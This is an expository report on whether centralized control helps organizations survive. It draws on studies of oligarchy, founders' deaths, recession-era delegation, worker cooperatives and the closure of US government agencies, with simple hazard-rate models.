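# Does centralized control make institutions and agents more self-perpetuating?

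## What centralization and persistence mean, and how survival is measured

Centralization is the degree to which final decisions rest with one person or one small group. A family firm whose owner approves every purchase is highly centralized. A cooperative whose members vote on the budget is much less so, and most companies, governments, churches and armed movements fall somewhere in between. Scholars have long disagreed about whether central control helps institutions last. A single leader can decide quickly and put down a revolt, but can also die without a successor or persist in a mistake because nobody can object. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies control the most capable systems and an AI in charge of an institution would not grow old.

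An institution is self-perpetuating if the way it operates helps it survive, as when a board picks its own new members. Whether centralization makes an institution more self-perpetuating depends a good deal on what we count as centralized and what we expect to last.

### Centralization, size and rules

Large organizations with many layers of managers and a thick rulebook are often less centralized than they look. *Dimensional research on organization structure* (Wagner, 2021) pooled 346 correlations from 155 publications that had measured these features separately. It defines decentralization as the spread of decision-making downward and outward in a hierarchy, and formalization as the writing down and keeping of rules. The two were almost unrelated, with an average correlation within a few hundredths of zero (1 would be a perfect relation) both in studies published up to 1997 and in later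 ones. The number of levels in the hierarchy had no consistent relation to centralization either. In the older studies, organizations with more levels were somewhat less centralized (a correlation of .24 between levels and decentralization), and in the newer ones they were somewhat more centralized (−.20), though the newer figure rests on only five samples.

One reason is that written rules can replace direct orders. In Peter Blau's 1970 study of 53 government employment agencies, one of the founding studies that Wagner recounts, the larger agencies were less centralized and had more written and uniform procedures. A director who cannot watch every local office can write a rule and leave the office to apply it. This is only a tendency, since in the newer studies uniform procedures went with more centralization. So evidence about large or bureaucratic organizations is not by itself evidence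 about centralized ones.

### Four things that can last

Persistence is the continued existence of a stated thing, which can be a leader's tenure, an organization, its rules or its goals, among others. Suppose a doctor founds a charity in 1950 to treat tuberculosis and writes rules that give her the final say on everything. By 1965 tuberculosis has become rare and the charity turns to asthma. The doctor retires in 1980, the trustees rewrite the rules in 1985 so that they decide by vote, and the charity is still open today. The goal lasted 15 years, the doctor's tenure 30, the rules 35, and the organization more than 75. The answer to whether her tight control made the charity persist therefore depends on which of these is measured.

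The most common mistake is to confuse a leader's tenure with the organization's lifespan. Entrenchment means that those in control make their own removal harder, whether or not this makes the organization last longer.

### Hazard rates

Researchers compare lifespans using the hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence ends in the next period, usually a year. If 1,000 organizations each face a constant hazard of 2% a year, about 20 end in the first year, and the share surviving after *t* years is 0.98^*t*. That share falls to one half after about 34 years, which is the median life, and about 670 organizations remain after 20 years. At a hazard of 13%, the median life is about 5 years, and about 60 of the 1,000 remain after 20 years.

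Unlike the average age at death, the hazard rate can be estimated using organizations that still exist, whose final lifespans are unknown. The rate can also vary, and much of the research examines how it changes with age, size or a change of leader.

A piece of bookkeeping keeps the leader's fate apart from the organization's. The formula is this report's own and not a result from the literature:

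*h = a + d × q*

Here *h* is the organization's yearly hazard rate, and *a* is the yearly chance that it ends from causes other than its leader's exit. The yearly rate at which leaders leave, whether by death, retirement or removal, is *d*, and *q* is the chance that such an exit ends the organization. Adding the risk from leaders' exits to *a* slightly overstates *h*, because both risks can occur in the same year, but the error is tiny at low rates. The following numbers are invented.

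| | *a* | *d* | *q* | *h* | Organization's median life | Leader's median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 3% | 20% | 5% | 4.0% | 17 years | 3 years |
| Central control, successor ready | 2% | 8% | 15% | 3.2% | 21 years | 8 years |
| Central control, no successor | 2% | 8% | 40% | 5.2% | 13 years | 8 years |

Both centralized organizations have a lower *a*, perhaps because they react faster, and a lower *d*, because their leaders are harder to remove. Both also have a higher *q*, because more depends on the person who leaves. The one with a successor ready outlasts the organization under shared control, while the one without a successor dies sooner, even though its leader stays more than twice as long as a leader under shared control. Centralization lengthens an organization's life here only if *q* is below 25%. Whether it is can't be deduced from centralization alone,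 so we need evidence.

Of the three quantities, *q* is the hardest to estimate, because an organization's collapse also removes its leader. Suppose ten leaders leave in a given year and four of their organizations close soon afterwards, but three of those four were already failing and their leaders left for that reason. Counting all ten exits puts *q* at 40%, while excluding those three leaves one closure in seven exits, or about 14%. Sudden deaths give a cleaner measure, since their timing usually has little to do with the organization's finances. However, they only measure the effect of unplanned exits, and a leader who retires after two years of training a replacement presumably does less damage.

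### Why central control might help

The best-known theory on this side is the iron law of oligarchy, the claim that organizations come under the control of a small group however democratic they were at the start. The sociologist Robert Michels based it on the socialist parties and trade unions of his day in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*. He argues that ten thousand members cannot meet and deliberate, so they elect delegates. The work becomes technical, and the delegates learn it while the members go back to their jobs. After some years hardly anyone else understands the budget or can steer a committee, and the members cannot replace a delegate at short notice. People who have held an office for long enough also come to regard it as their property, and by then the leaders are "stable and irremovable".

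Michels thought this indispensability was the main source of a leader's power, and he collected cases of leaders who used it. In 1864 Ferdinand Lassalle, president of the General Association of German Workers, threatened to resign over a proposed change in the rules, and the association expelled the critic who had proposed it. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with party members over the general strike, and voters reelected all but three of them.

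The iron law plainly implies that leaders last longer. It probably implies that the organization does too, because its leaders now depend on it for their living and want to preserve it. But the theory predicts that the organization's original goals will be short-lived, since leaders with a stake in its survival will change its aims to suit. Michels expected even the most revolutionary party to become conservative as it grew.

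Michels's theory can also be tested on organizations that seem unlikely to fit it. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) analyzed every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis (websites that volunteers write and edit together) hosted by the company Wikia. Anyone could open an account, but administrators held formal authority. If Michels was right, then as a wiki grew, it should have become less likely to appoint new administrators, and its existing administrators should have done more of the administrative work and more often undone the contributions of experienced members. All three happened. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors, the odds of adding an administrator were 0.81 times as high. If the logarithm is the natural one, those odds would fall by nearly half in a wiki that grew twentyfold. A 1% rise in accounts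 also went with a 3% rise in administrators' administrative activity and a 5% rise in the number of experienced members' contributions that they reversed.

New appointments may have fallen simply because a wiki with enough administrators needs few more. The reversals are harder to explain that way. Shaw and Hill measured entrenchment, however, and did not test whether the wikis with the most closed leadership stayed active longer. By choosing the largest wikis, they also left out those that never became active. Not every community fits the pattern. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. That study covers one policy on one site, so it does not contradict an average across 683 other wikis.

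Central control may also speed up decisions. *Michels, Robert*, an encyclopedia entry on his work, lists the need for rapid decisions among the pressures that produce oligarchy. A union that must ballot its branches before answering a lockout may answer too late. If central control saves organizations in such cases, it lowers *a*.

Suppressing rivals lowers *d* and may also lower *a* if it prevents the organization from splitting. Michels described how leaders of the German Socialist Party took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, barred members from writing for the capitalist press, and pressed suspected rebels to give up independent journals and publish in papers the leadership controlled. When the leaders could not suppress a new youth movement, they put themselves at its head, with a central committee on which the young socialists held four of the twelve seats.

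### Why it might do harm

The same methods also make leaders harder to replace, because an organization that removes every plausible rival to its leader has no plausible successor left. Michels recorded this problem in the German party, which kept newcomers on probation for so long that it ran short of capable younger people. He asked what party could find efficient substitutes overnight for leaders who had taken years to learn their work. He was describing *q*, though he did not call it that.

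Centralization also leaves leaders poorly informed, even when no one involved is stupid or malicious. The head of a centralized body relies on reports from people whose careers he controls, so they have good reason to soften bad news. The more decisions he reserves for himself, the more such reports he needs and the less he can check any of them.

A mistake at the centre also reaches everywhere at once. Branches that decide for themselves can try different things and copy what works, but a single office in charge has to correct its own mistakes. Rivals might correct them, but Michels noted that established leaders tend to brand their critics as incompetents and demagogues, and sometimes the critics they silence are right. So centralization can raise *a* as well as lower it. The table above assumed that it lowers *a*, which favours centralization.

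Perhaps the answer depends on circumstances. *Organizational Ecology* (Carroll, 1984) reviews the field of that name, which studies how populations of organizations arise, change and die. In the line of work it describes, the best predictor of survival is the combination of an organization's form and the conditions around it. If this holds for centralization, speed would probably matter most when an organization is under attack, and independent correction when it faces an unfamiliar problem. The average effect across all organizations could then be near zero even if centralization had large, opposite effects in these two situations.

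### Structural inertia

Organizational ecology also has a theory that supports neither side. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection favours organizations that resist changing their core features, a resistance they called structural inertia. Singh and Lumsden (1990) explain the reasoning in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*. Customers, courts and members prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires an organization to reproduce its structure every day, which it gets better at with age, as people learn their roles and outsiders come to rely on them. The stability that makes an organization reliable also makes its structure hard to change, so organizations with rigid structures die less often.

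Hannan and Freeman named four core features of an organization: its mission, form of authority, basic technology, and general marketing strategy. Centralization is part of the form of authority. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) diagram of the theory, an attempt at core change leads to a new structure, which raises the risk of failure. An old firm with a new system of authority is like a new firm in that its people have to learn who decides what.

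On this account, changing the form of authority endangers an organization, whichever form it adopts. A company runs this risk when it replaces its founder's personal rule with a committee, or a committee with a strong chief executive. If a centralized and a decentralized organization have each kept their form of authority for thirty years, the theory gives no reason to expect either to outlast the other. In the formula, a change of authority is a temporary rise in *a*. Start-ups that abandon their founders' model of management are a natural place to look for this rise.

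*Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) tries to explain why changing an organization endangers it. When one unit changes its rules, the units under it break the new rules without having done anything different. They adjust, and their adjustments put other units in breach. The paper's example is General Motors, which in 1920 adopted a plan for a middle way between pure centralization and pure decentralization. By Alfred Sloan's account, changes in product policy, coordination and finance had to follow, and nobody could have deduced from the plan the forms of organization that eventually evolved. While a reorganization lasts, the firm misses opportunities, so its resources shrink and its hazard rate rises. The effect is larger in organizations whose parts are tightly connected and slow to respond. A change in who holds final authority would seem a bad case, because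 it starts in the unit that sets rules for all the others.

Hannan and colleagues judged that research generally supports the theory's basic insights, though their verdict carries a little less weight because Hannan is one of the theory's two inventors. They also wrote that restricting the theory to the four listed features "now seems unfounded". In practice, researchers had been calling almost anything a core feature, which makes the theory easier to confirm than it should be. The cascade model improves on this by tying the danger of a change to how many other units have to adjust, which could in principle be measured.

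### Traps in the evidence

Arguments from long-lived institutions often suffer from survivorship bias, because dead organizations are harder to study than old ones. Carroll cites a 1932 study of colleges in 16 states that covered the period from before the Civil War to 1927. Of the 516 colleges in it, 412 had died. Even if the oldest American universities had a run of powerful presidents, that would not show that the presidents helped them survive unless we also knew how many of the 412 had powerful presidents.

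An organization's growth or decline can also change how centralized it is. Michels himself argued that growth makes organizations oligarchic. A survey would then find that large, established organizations have concentrated leadership, even if that concentration had not helped them become large or established. Failing organizations often give one person emergency powers, and those that fail anyway then count as centralized organizations that died. Structural inertia makes these cases harder to interpret, because the late change of authority may itself have contributed to the failure.

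Age and size also complicate the comparison. New organizations fail more often than old ones, and small ones more often than large ones, which ecologists call the liabilities of newness and smallness. New, small organizations are also very often controlled by their founder. Carroll reports that more than three-quarters of the 4.2 million businesses operating in the United States in 1952 had fewer than four paid employees, and only 0.1% had more than a thousand. A raw comparison of centralized and decentralized businesses therefore largely compares very small businesses with large ones. Researchers can adjust for size, but if centralization affects growth, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

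Singh and Lumsden discuss a subtler problem with age, called population heterogeneity. If 500 organizations face a constant annual hazard of 2% and another 500 face 13%, the hazard for the whole group is 7.5% in the first year, about 4.6% after ten years and about 2.9% after twenty. Organizations seem to grow safer with age because the fragile ones die off sooner, even though each organization's hazard stays the same. Some of the apparent benefit of age in real data may come from this effect, although Hannan found that the benefit remained in models that allowed for such hidden differences. A leader's long tenure can mislead in the same way, because leaders who last disproportionately lead organizations that were sound to begin with.

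Researchers disagree about what counts as death. Carroll lists dissolution, absorption by merger and radical transformation. The choice of definition can greatly change the number of survivors. Of the thousands of American firms in business during the Revolution, 13 survived in 1977 as independent firms and seven as recognizable divisions of other companies, so counting divisions raises the total from 13 to 20. Radical transformation causes the most trouble as a category, because if a change in the form of authority is itself a kind of death, the claim that such changes cause death becomes true by definition.

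Counting mergers as deaths can badly distort the comparison between centralized and decentralized institutions. Consolidation reduced the number of school districts in the United States from 127,108 in 1930 to 15,174 in 1974. The territory of a merged district still had public schooling, but it lost separate control over it. Counting every absorbed district as a death gives small local districts a hazard rate of nearly 5% a year. That rate could be mistaken for strong evidence that decentralized school government does not last, even though the districts lost their separate control through centralization.

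## Companies: management models, founders' deaths and recessions

Companies open and close in large numbers and leave tax and payroll records, so researchers can count the failures as well as the survivors. Studies of central control in companies have examined how founders planned to supervise their staff, what happens when a founder dies, how much headquarters lets plant managers decide, and whether owners or workers have the final vote. The results differ among these kinds of study.

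### Autocracy and commitment in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s to June 2001. Each firm was at most ten years old and had at least ten employees when it entered the sample. Interviewers asked a founder whether they had started with an organizational model in mind. The researchers coded the answers on three points: what would attach employees to the firm, how the firm would select them, and what would keep their work on track. Five of the 36 possible combinations stood out as coherent models.

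Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared how often firms with each founding model failed. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, vanished without a trace, or was sold in what analysts and journalists described as a defeat, but not if its founder sold it at a good price.

| Founding model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Firms (of 156) | Hazard of failure (engineering = 1) |
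|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 1 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 0.3 |
| Commitment | Emotional bond with the company | Cultural fit | Peers | 11 | No failures |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 0.6 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 2.3 |

The other 70 firms had mixed models. Autocratic firms had the highest estimated hazard, more than twice that of engineering firms, but the estimate is not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.6 to 9, so autocratic firms could be somewhat safer than engineering firms or many times more fragile. Only five firms began as autocracies, about 3% of the sample, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives the same share for a slightly larger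 set of 167 firms.

The commitment firms' perfect survival record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Overall, 28 of the 154 firms in the failure analysis (18%) failed. If the eleven commitment firms had each faced that average risk, all of them would still have survived about one time in nine.

"Autocracy" also doesn't mean quite the same thing as centralization here. The label describes a firm that pays people well enough to stay, hires them for specific skills and has a boss watch them work. A founder who trusts programmers to supervise one another may still decide all strategy alone, but his company would count as engineering or commitment in the Stanford coding. One result for autocracy is statistically significant. Among the 42 firms that went public after entering the sample, those founded as autocracies grew about 5% a month more slowly in market value than engineering firms. However,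 that result can be based on at most five companies, and it concerns growth rather than survival.

In about half the firms, the chief executive at the time of sampling held a different model from the founder's. The study's main finding is that these firms had roughly three times the hazard of failure. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive without changing the model made no appreciable difference, but only 18 firms did this, so the estimate is imprecise. In a side analysis, Hannan and colleagues found that the departure of a founder who had been chief executive did no harm apart from the effect of any change of model.

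This fits the theory of structural inertia, which predicts that changing core features is dangerous in any direction. It tells us little about centralizing in particular. The most common move between named models was from engineering to bureaucracy, which 12 firms made, and only two firms became autocracies after starting as something else. The researchers found no robust pattern in which transitions helped or hurt, but so few firms made each one that they were unlikely to find a pattern.

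Some firms may also have changed models because they were already in trouble. Rigoglioso (2007), in an account of the research for Stanford's business school, reports that firms sometimes tightened their controls under pressure from investors when money was short. Hannan and colleagues partly guarded against this by measuring changes of model before the period in which they counted failures, and by adjusting for revenue and venture funding. Those adjustments probably wouldn't account for cases where investors had privately lost patience with a firm.

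Hannan thought that the best model depends on size. In Rigoglioso's article he says that when a company tries to scale up, "bureaucratic and autocratic models work better", but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. If he is right, a founder must choose between starting with a form of control that suits a large company and making a risky switch later. The 2006 results include no direct test of whether these models work better when a company scales up. The article also states that bureaucratic and autocratic models lead to the highest failure rates, but the 2006 estimates don't fully support this. Bureaucracies had a lower estimated hazard of failure than engineering firms, and neither bureaucracies nor autocracies differed significantly from engineering firms.

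### When a founder dies

Founders mostly left the Stanford firms because someone chose that they should, so founders' deaths are a cleaner test of what losing a founder does. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits. Small startups mainly closed, while larger ones tended to stay open but shrink, with sales down by about 60% on average. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the data came from tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and a founder was anyone who held at least 10% of the firm at the start.

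*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version of the research, looked only at founders who owned more than half the shares. The founder died in 205 of the 16,127 such firms. Becker and Hvide paired each of these with a similar firm, started in the same year, whose founder lived. The founder's death reduced firm survival by about 25%.

Heirs choosing to shut down a business they had never wanted is unlikely to explain all the damage, because the firms were also twice as likely to go bankrupt. Bankruptcy in Norway means that creditors take control, which heirs seldom choose. The damage extended beyond tiny firms and was strong in those with up to eight employees. There was no clear effect in the largest fifth, but those firms varied so much that an effect would have been hard to detect.

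An even larger American study, *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023), used census and payroll records on startups founded between 1990 and 2015. In about 25,000 of them, a member of the original team aged 60 or younger died within the startup's first six years. The study matched each of these with a startup of the same age, industry, state and legal form, and with a team of similar size and average age. In corporations, founders were defined as people who were on the payroll from the first quarter and among the three best paid in the first year. In firms with a sole owner, the founders were the owner and the two best-paid employees. Everyone else who worked at the startup in its first year was an "early joiner".

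A founder's death raised the chance that the firm closed within a year by about 26 percentage points. An early joiner's death raised it by about 2. After five years, the gap for founders was still about 24 points, so nearly all the harm to survival came in the first year. An earlier version, *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021), pooled founders with early joiners and found an increase of 12 points in the first year, or 160% of the rate in matched firms. That implies that 7% or 8% of the matched firms closed in the same year.

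These figures are about the closest anyone has come to measuring *q*, the chance that a leader's exit ends the organization. When the founder of a young American firm dies suddenly, *q* is roughly one in four. That is close to the break-even point in the earlier invented example, so *q* can be large enough to cancel a sizable advantage in everything else.

Founders' deaths hurt small teams much more. The 2023 estimates imply that a founder's death cut employment over the following years by about 28% and revenue by about 32% in startups with five or fewer remaining team members, compared with about 11% and 9% in those with more. These averages include firms that closed. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to organization capital, meaning the routines, contacts and unwritten knowledge that set a firm apart, because each person in a small team holds a larger share of it. Some of the gap is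 probably also due to lost labor, since a founder in a team of three may do a third of the work.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies depend less on their founders as they mature. In the 2015 Norwegian data, the effects of a founder's death were weaker in firms more than seven years old. In the final version, firms more than eight years old still suffered a major and persistent loss of sales. Choi and colleagues found no weakening of the effect with age in firms up to 11 years old. A founder's death reduced employment by 25% in firms aged five or less and by 24% in older ones.

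Much later in a company's life, its founder's death may even help it. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of senior managers' deaths at 53 listed American companies. On average, share prices fell when a chief executive died but rose when he had also founded the company. Presumably investors thought some of these founders had stayed too long. Share prices reflect expected profits, so this is evidence that entrenched founders can be costly, not that their companies were about to close.

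Although *q* is large for sudden deaths, founders' deaths cause few business failures because they are rare. Only 205 of the 16,127 majority owners in Norway (1.3%) died during the study. If a quarter of their firms closed as a result, that is about 50 closures among 16,127 companies. Far more founders retire, sell or lose their jobs, so these departures matter more for the overall hazard rate, and in the Stanford study a founder's departure from the top post did no detectable harm. This is compatible with the Norwegian finding because the Stanford firms had at least ten employees, many had venture investors who could find a replacement, and a board can time a departure it has planned. So *q* seems to be high for a sudden loss in a small, young firm and much lower for an arranged succession in a bigger one.

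### Delegation to plant managers in the Great Recession

A company can be centralized without depending on any particular person. For example, headquarters may have to approve every decision at a distant factory, no matter who runs headquarters. The recession of 2008–09 tested this kind of centralization, and there was no agreement beforehand about what would happen. In June 2009 the Economist Intelligence Unit advised firms to centralize their decisions, but by August it was publishing advice to decentralize them.

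Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, set out both arguments in one model. A plant manager knows the local situation but has interests of his own, such as keeping his staff. A chief executive who retains control can overrule a bad choice, but only if she can tell from the plant's results that the choice was bad. The net gain from centralization is

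*P × (1 − α) × k − C*

Here *P* is the chance that the chief executive can tell from the results what the manager chose, and *α* is the chance that the manager's preferred choice is also the most profitable one. When it isn't, that choice costs the firm *k*. Monitoring costs *C*.

A recession has two opposing effects on the gain from centralization in this formula. It raises *k*, because someone has to close projects and lay people off and the local manager will resist. It also lowers *P*, because in a turbulent market a plant may lose money for reasons that have nothing to do with its manager. Suppose that *α* is 0.5, *k* is 10, *C* is 2 and the chief executive can identify half of the choices (*P* = 0.5). Centralization then gains the firm 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 0.5. If a recession raises *k* alone, to 14, the gain rises to 1.5. But if results also become so noisy that she can identify only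 one choice in five (*P* = 0.2), centralization loses the firm 0.6, and it would do better to leave the decision to the plant.

To find out which effect was larger, Aghion and colleagues used two surveys from before the crisis that measured how much power headquarters delegated to plant managers. One covered firms in eight European countries, Japan and the United States. The other, which they built with the US Census Bureau, covered American manufacturing plants. They measured how hard the recession hit each industry by changes in its exports and by how durable its products were, since people can put off buying a car more easily than food.

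In the industries that the recession hit hardest, decentralized firms were more likely to survive than centralized rivals, and their sales, productivity and profits grew faster. Aghion and colleagues estimate that differences in how much firms delegate account for about 15% of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. Countries whose firms delegate more, such as the United States, fared better.

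Turbulence seems to be why delegation helped. The researchers measured it by product churn, the rate at which an industry's plants add new products and drop old ones, which rises sharply in recessions. Delegation protected plants in industries where a bad shock coincided with a rise in churn. The results were similar with a second measure of turbulence, stock market volatility, which was available for all ten countries. If the need for tough cuts had mattered most, centralized firms should have had the advantage in these industries.

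Firms were not randomly assigned to delegate, and well-run companies may delegate more because they have managers worth trusting. The timing of the surveys rules out the crisis as the cause of the delegation. If better management explains the advantage, it must also explain why the advantage appeared where markets were most turbulent. It might, since good management presumably helps most in a crisis. The results held up under placebo tests and a wide range of controls, and fears of bankruptcy or changes in the cost of coordination did not explain them.

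The survival finding is also harder to interpret because the American survey followed individual plants, and a headquarters that closes a plant may be saving the company. Centralized control could therefore lead to more plant closures while helping the firm as a whole. This can't explain all the results, because decentralized plants also had faster growth in sales and productivity, and the international survey followed whole firms. But it is a reason to trust the finding on performance somewhat more than the one on survival.

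With that reservation, this is the best evidence from companies on centralization proper. A recession is both an attack and an unfamiliar problem, so it might have favoured either quick central decisions or local judgement. In fact it favoured local judgement. This doesn't imply that centralized firms do worse in calm industries, where a chief executive can easily interpret a plant's results and, according to the model, has more reason to keep control. Aghion and colleagues also found that firms which suffered large shocks appeared more likely to decentralize afterwards, though slowly, contrary to the common view that organizations in trouble centralize.

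### Firms that workers control

Worker-managed firms spread final authority about as widely as a business can. In Uruguay, each member of such a firm has one vote in a general assembly, however much money they have invested. The assembly elects a council, which usually picks the managers. Economists have given many reasons to expect these firms to fail. Members who will retire in five years may prefer higher pay now to an investment that pays off in ten. Banks may hesitate to lend to a firm whose workers can vote themselves a raise. And members of different ages and in different jobs may disagree about what the firm should do, whereas investors share an interest in profits.

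Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, tested this on Uruguay's monthly social security records from January 1997 to July 2009, which covered all producer cooperatives and conventional firms in 112 industries. Many Uruguayan cooperatives are worker-managed only on paper, because hired employees without a vote do most of the work. Burdín therefore counted a cooperative as worker-managed only if it started with at most one employee for every five members.

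After Burdín excluded very small firms and adjusted for the payroll tax exemption that worker-managed firms enjoy, their hazard of dissolution was 29% lower than that of conventional firms. If conventional firms had a hypothetical hazard of 10% a year, their median life would be between six and seven years, and that of worker-managed firms would be more than nine. An earlier version of the paper, *Does workers' control affect firm survival?* (Burdín 2012), put the reduction at between 24% and 38%, depending on the method.

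The difference in survival could reflect selection. Founding a worker-managed firm in Uruguay takes at least six people who are willing to share control, and they may find it harder to borrow, so weak projects might never start. One optimistic person can open a conventional shop and close it within the year. Dropping very small firms from the comparison helps, and Burdín also used models that allow for hidden differences in robustness between firms. Such models usually assume that these differences are unrelated to the type of firm, which would be false if selection were at work. His data also could not distinguish a failure from a profitable sale to another company. Conventional firms are presumably easier to sell, so this could make them look more fragile than they are, although he thought such sales were rare.

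When a conventional company fails, its workers sometimes reopen it under their own control. Dean (2024), in *Worker takeovers*, identified these "recovered firms" in Uruguayan records from 1996 to 2013 by looking for cooperatives in which most of the founding members had come from the same collapsing company in the same industry. Although recovered firms start at a disadvantage, he found that they lasted longer than both other worker-managed firms and conventional ones. Dean also cites a 2004 study by Virginie Pérotin, which found that French cooperatives started from scratch were more likely to close than recovered ones.

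Recovered firms had already failed once as businesses, so it is hard to argue that they last because only the healthiest businesses become worker-managed. On average, only 35% of the old company's workers joined the new one, and only 26% of its best-paid fifth did. Some selection remains, because workers choose which failed companies are worth reviving and nobody records the ones they leave alone. Recovered firms also inherit some of the old company's scale, and their members already know the work and one another.

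Dean's other findings suggest a different reason why these firms last so long. Their workers earned less than comparable workers elsewhere. Workers in Uruguay who lost a job and had to change industries earned about 40% less a year later, so accepting a pay cut to keep the firm open can be sensible. An owner who lives on the profits would close the same firm. Dean warns that firms can survive without performing well, and the results of a Uruguayan government fund support this. Between 2013 and 2015 the fund lent 70 million dollars to 20 worker-managed firms, 18 of them recovered firms. By 2018 only four had closed, but the fund had lost 65 million dollars.

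Burdín, too, thought that the survival advantage came from steadier employment. If so, a firm's survival depends more on the interests of the people who control it than on how many of them there are. A company with ten thousand shareholders also has widely spread votes, but its shareholders have no jobs to protect there and would probably let it close. The Uruguayan results show that firms can last a long time under one very decentralized form of control, which is more than most theories predicted, but they don't show that firms last longer because control is spread out.

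Shared control also doesn't necessarily last as long as the firm. According to a theory that both Burdín and Dean discuss, successful worker-managed firms tend to replace departing members with hired employees, who have no claim on the profits. A small group of remaining members would eventually control an ordinary company. This resembles the process Michels described, though the motive here is money more than office.

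### Authority and dependence

The founder-death studies may not be evidence against central control. Founders tend to control their companies, and the companies suffer when they die, but something other than authority may make founders hard to replace. Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with those of chief executives who had not. The founders' deaths did much more damage, although both groups held the same office. According to Monash, the damage was smaller when the founder had invested money but did not work in the firm. Such a founder may have plenty of votes, but the daily business doesn't depend on him.

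In the American data, early joiners were very unlikely to own any of the business, yet an early joiner's death reduced both employment and revenue by about 6%, and the damage was still visible ten years later. When someone who had joined in the second year died, the firm recovered within a few years. A founder's death also did more harm in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where success depends on relationships with particular customers. The loss of employment was about a fifth larger than in consumer industries, and the loss of revenue about two-fifths larger. These results suggest that firms depend on people's knowledge and customer relationships, whether or not those people give the orders.

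Concentrated ownership seems to make a founder's death more damaging. A founder's death cut employment by about 34% in sole proprietorships and about 20% in corporations, while an early joiner's death did no detectable harm in sole proprietorships. This would make sense if sole owners keep everything important to themselves. But a sole proprietorship has no legal existence apart from its owner, so part of the difference is probably due to law rather than management.

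The evidence from founders' deaths mainly measures how much a company depends on one person, which raises *q*. Centralization can create that dependence, but a company can also depend on one person without being centralized. It can reduce the dependence and keep central control by training a successor and making sure that someone else knows the customers. The Stanford finding about changing models concerns the disruption caused by a change, whether authority becomes more or less centralized. The recession study examines centralization itself, as does the comparison with worker-managed firms, though less cleanly. Both bear mostly on *a*, the risk of ending for reasons other than a leader's exit. Neither shows that central control helps companies survive, and in turbulent industries it appears to have hurt them.

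## Government agencies and international organizations

A public agency usually closes because someone with power over it decides to close it, whereas a company usually closes when it runs out of money. In the United States, a president can generally close an agency that a president created by order, but closing one that Congress created by statute is supposed to take a new law. If control by one person makes an agency easier to end, agencies under the president's control should have shorter lives than those partly outside it. On the whole they do, although the power to abolish an agency matters less than one would expect.

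### How often agencies end

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* traced the agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, about 15%, had ended by 1973. At that rate, about 0.3% a year, half of all agencies would last more than 200 years.

By contrast, Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although the article gives 62%. Over the 6,550 agency-years in the data, the termination rate was about 3.8% a year, which implies a median life of about 18 years.

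Some of this gap comes from what each author counted as a death. Kaufman required that the boundary around a group of people disappear. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) used a stricter rule than Lewis and did not count a new name and some new functions as a death. Even so, of the 63 New Deal organizations it followed from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, only 16 still existed in 2007.

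| | Agencies followed | Ended | Approximate hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments in 1923 | 15% by 1973 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | Created 1946–97 | 59% by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | Created 1933–36 | 75% by 2007 | 2.5% |

If Lewis's agencies would have had the same death rate as the New Deal bodies under the stricter rule, the definition accounts for 1.3 of the 3.5 percentage points between his rate and Kaufman's, or a little over a third. This comparison of two different populations is crude and probably exaggerates the effect of the definition. The New Deal bodies died faster when young, with 54% lasting no more than 12 years, compared with 49% of Lewis's agencies. Their average hazard is lower partly because the 16 survivors each added about seventy years without a death.

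In a second check, *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues reached a similar result. They studied 142 independent federal agencies (those outside the cabinet departments) from 1935 to 2011. They, too, counted some agencies as surviving that Lewis's rule would have counted as dead. In 1949, for example, the National Archives moved into another agency and got a new name and new duties, but it kept its building, its staff and its head. They still counted 74 deaths, and another agency replaced, absorbed or merged with the old one in only eight of those cases.

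Most of the gap therefore seems to come from Kaufman's choice of agencies. He compared two years, so an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1945 appears in neither list. The agencies he followed had already survived their early years by 1923, and many performed core functions of the state. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency's founding. They argue that politicians need some years to judge an agency because they learn about it mainly from its rare public failures. Politicians also hesitate because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. That expense would also explain why agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was high, even though closing them is usually described as a way to save money.

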